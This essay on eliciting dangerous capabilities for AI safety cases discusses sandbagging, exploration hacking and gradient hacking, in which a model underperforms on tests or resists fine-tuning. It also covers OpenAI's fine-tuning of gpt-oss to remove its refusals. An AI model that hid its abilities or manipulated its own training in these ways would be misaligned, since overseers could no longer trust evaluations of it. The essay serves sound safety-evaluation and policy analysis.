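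### Whether the exercises stand for the danger

An exercise best supports an inability argument when it is an easier part of the dangerous task. *Safety Cases* considers the danger of a model surviving and earning money on the internet by itself, and suggests an exercise in which the model tries to open an account on a site for paid online work. A model that can't do that is unlikely to manage the rest of the task.

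A company that wants to release its model could pick exercises the model is bad at, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside review of the exercises. They also recommend giving the exercises to novices and apprentices to find out what level of skill each score corresponds to.

Evaluators may also not have thought of the dangerous use, which is a harder problem. Goemans and colleagues accept that their exercises cover only known types of attack. They propose that the company watch for new types after release and have a plan for taking the model offline. They concede that the harm might come too quickly for this to work, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The plan also fails if people have already downloaded the weights.

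### Standing in for attackers, and for the model itself

In the Redwood Research essay mentioned earlier, Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation (any procedure intended to bring out a model's best performance). Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model through prompting, training or tools. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in ordinary use triggers behaviour that did not appear in the tests.

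Clymer thinks that how well evaluators can stand in for human attackers depends mainly on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. Goemans and colleagues also match the effort required of evaluators to the attacker. A modest attempt may be enough to represent amateurs, but to represent a well-resourced state, evaluators should keep revising their prompts, tools and training until no easily fixable failures remain and further work brings little improvement.

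One objection is that thousands of outsiders may try things the evaluators did not, such as other formats for the training data. Clymer concedes that no team can match the whole open-source community, but replies that evaluators can read whatever it publishes and so keep up with terrorists who read the same material. This is a good reply if the evaluators repeat their tests as new methods appear, but it doesn't cover private knowledge. A state might use a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on better examples than the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold to allow for this, although someone then has to guess how much the better examples would help.

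Adding evaluators helps less against the risk that the model itself will use abilities none of them found. The model might do worse on a test than it could because its training made it avoid harmful tasks, or because it imitates what a person would write. It might also underperform deliberately to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer expects that training a model to help with every request would remove a general reluctance to do harm, but might leave sandbagging limited to a few important tests. In January 2025 he did not think models could sandbag so selectively. Developers have to reassess this for each new model.

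If developers can't rule out that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, they can fine-tune it on the dangerous task. This helps only if the model also underperforms during training, because training can't correct behaviour that never appears. Clymer gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, one of which is secretly cooperating with another model. If the model sandbags only on that task, training it on the five training tasks may do nothing to stop it. Oak, the model locked only on computer-security exercises, behaved similarly when Taylor and colleagues trained it on other subjects.

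### Whether training rewards the model's best performance

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger is more optimistic about fine-tuning under certain conditions. He thinks testing an advanced model without fine-tuning is unreliable because a model that recognises the test can answer strategically. He considers reinforcement fine-tuning better, but it fails if the model avoids trying the successful strategy, which is called exploration hacking. He has the most confidence in supervised fine-tuning when the developer randomly splits one set of examples into training and test items.

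A model could defeat that method only by influencing how training changes its own weights, which is called gradient hacking. For instance, it might commit to failing badly at the task if its goals ever changed, so that training would tend to preserve those goals. To do this, it would need to know in detail how training affects its own workings. Hubinger therefore thinks developers can probably trust this kind of test until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model can edit its own weights or keep a record of its commitments.

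*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* offers some evidence for this view. Researchers have tried to build models whose safety training survives later fine-tuning. One method, TAR, adjusts the weights for this purpose, yet a few hundred steps of training undo the protection. Resisting fine-tuning should be harder for a model that can affect only its own outputs and internal signals than for researchers who control its whole training. The argument is weaker if TAR is a poor method, as the post acknowledges.

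Clymer is more worried about "boring failures" that involve no resistance, such as too few examples or training that never converges. The multiplication experiments support his concern, since GPT-2 Small failed with one training method and succeeded with another, and gradient hacking is not a plausible explanation for the failure.

Fine-tuning also mostly failed to recover the hidden abilities of Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models. This result addresses an objection Hubinger could make to the GPT-2 example, that he is concerned with abilities a model hides and GPT-2 did not already know how to multiply. Researchers had deliberately blocked the abilities in the circuit-broken models, so the result doesn't show that a model could resist training by itself. It does show that ruling out gradient hacking is not enough to make a failed fine-tuning job trustworthy evidence that a model lacks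 an ability.

Even expert demonstrations may not suit the model imitating them. Clymer points out that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that works well for it. People can partly compensate by spending far longer on each example, perhaps a week on something the agent does in five minutes.

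A model might also recognise its own writing. It could then reproduce human demonstrations faithfully in training but underperform in the test, where it has to continue text it wrote itself. Clymer mentions a proposal to alternate model-written and human-written passages at irregular intervals, so the model can't predict whose text comes next.

When good demonstrations don't exist, Hubinger suggests supervised training on weak examples, then reinforcement learning to improve on them. People can also tell the model to try a particular strategy, then check that it does. Hubinger notes that the combined method is safe only while the model can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate. If nobody can demonstrate or even describe the winning strategy, a failure gives little reason to think the training rewarded the model's best performance.

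### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

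They mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same tools OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which brought the model's refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining its general abilities. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training.

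They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused. The trained model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by only one point on that test. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3.

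In cybersecurity, training made little difference, and the small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

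The large gains in biology work somewhat like a positive control, because they show that the training could change what the model did. There was no such evidence for the cybersecurity training. Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. However, these attempts all used simple tools and a small collection of challenges, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

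The model failed many of the cybersecurity tasks because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, problems that have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues see these as general weaknesses that a little extra training would not fix, since the model had already had extensive training of that kind. This is plausible, but an attacker might get around some of these weaknesses with better software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that software that divides the work among several agents has helped in other research, and that they did not try it.

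They also did not train the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from its pre-training data, and they say that doing so might bring larger gains. They have some indirect evidence that those gains would not be easy to get. The earlier model o4-mini did about as well as gpt-oss in biology, although OpenAI had not cut back its biology data in the same way.

An attacker who fails can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker could feasibly make that many attempts against a copy of a program on their own computer, but the owner of a live system would probably notice. The same score could therefore be reassuring about attacks on live systems but worrying about attacks that can be developed on a local copy.

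Much of the argument depends on the comparison with o3. If OpenAI underestimated how dangerous o3 was, it may have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss too. The comparison with other companies' open models errs on the side of caution, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models. They probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss, and so overestimated how much its release would add.

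### How access changes the test

OpenAI could choose the training method, remove refusals and start from a nearly finished version of its model. Outside evaluators often have much less access. Those who tested GPT-4 before its release could not fine-tune it, as one of them explains in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*. They looked for mistakes that fine-tuning would probably have removed, such as invented facts, and corrected them by hand to see whether the model could then finish the task. Sometimes they had it suggest several next steps and chose the best one themselves.

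Having a person correct the model's mistakes is a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning when the model's weaknesses are known. It may even overstate the model's ability, since the person might contribute some of it. But evaluators can correct only the mistakes they recognise, and they can't discover a strategy that only training would have produced.

How much access evaluators need depends on how much access others will have. If people can only send prompts to a model, evaluators may not need fine-tuning. If the company sells fine-tuning, evaluators need to test what a customer could achieve under the company's screening rules. If the company publishes the weights, or they might be stolen, evaluators should assume that attackers will train the model on the exact task they want it to perform.

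Developers have been slow to test this way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. Before the gpt-oss study, he found that only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it was keeping the commitment. A commenter who had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 recalled colleagues agreeing that fine-tuning would come later, but almost three years on it was still not the norm.

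### What the European code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets detailed requirements for elicitation. It applies to developers of general-purpose AI who sign it, and covers models that could pose risks on a very large scale. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and minimise the risk that evaluators miss what a model can do or that the model deceives them. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what relevant attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model, including any tools it will have. These requirements cover both of Clymer's concerns, human misuse and the model's own behaviour.

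The code lists fine-tuning as an example of a suitable technique, along with better prompts, tools and more computing power during the test. It doesn't clearly require fine-tuning in every evaluation. A developer could argue that prompting is enough for a model whose users can't train it, but that argument would be much harder to make about a model with published weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with this part of the code.

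The resource requirements may matter just as much. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and information about its internal signals. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That would rule out many hurried tests, though fine-tuning a large model in several ways could easily take longer.

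The elicitation requirements do not mention a positive control or an estimate of how likely the methods are to detect a dangerous ability. A developer could use the latest methods and still not know that likelihood. A regulator might reasonably ask for both the control and the estimate, because the code elsewhere requires scientific rigour and reproducible results.

The code is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

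### Why a limited bound can be enough, and why it expires

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can rule out every future method, but a release decision doesn't usually require that. The company needs to know what likely attackers could achieve with their time, money and skill. It might claim, for example, that nobody who spends less than $10 million on computing will bring its model up to the dangerous score in the next six months. The European code describes one kind of adversary almost as precisely, as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, though it does so for cyberattacks and not for elicitation.

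Even a well-supported claim of this kind could be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that such an attacker could make the model dangerous, and that the evaluators have an 80% chance of detecting this if it is true. A failed attempt then lowers the 10% to about 2%, by the formula given earlier. A 2% chance might be acceptable if the worst result were a small fraud, but not if it were an epidemic.

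The claim also gets weaker with time, because methods improve and computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an attack halved every year, one that cost $40 million in 2025 would cost $5 million in 2028, which is within the $10 million budget. New tools can change the result much faster, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that keeps learning after release might also acquire the missing ability. *Safety Cases* describes a hypothetical model that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

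A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin of safety, which it measures by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, a moderate improvement in methods is unlikely to make it dangerous. The margin shrinks as models improve. According to *Safety Cases*, a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The developer could then no longer use an inability argument and would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model would not misuse its abilities.

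If the weights are secure, the developer can also repeat the evaluation, and restrict or withdraw the model if a later fine-tuning attempt succeeds. Clymer suggests dividing a model's time in use into short periods and testing again whenever tools or training methods have changed enough to matter. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss too, but it can't recall downloaded copies, so its 2025 estimate had to allow for training methods not yet invented.
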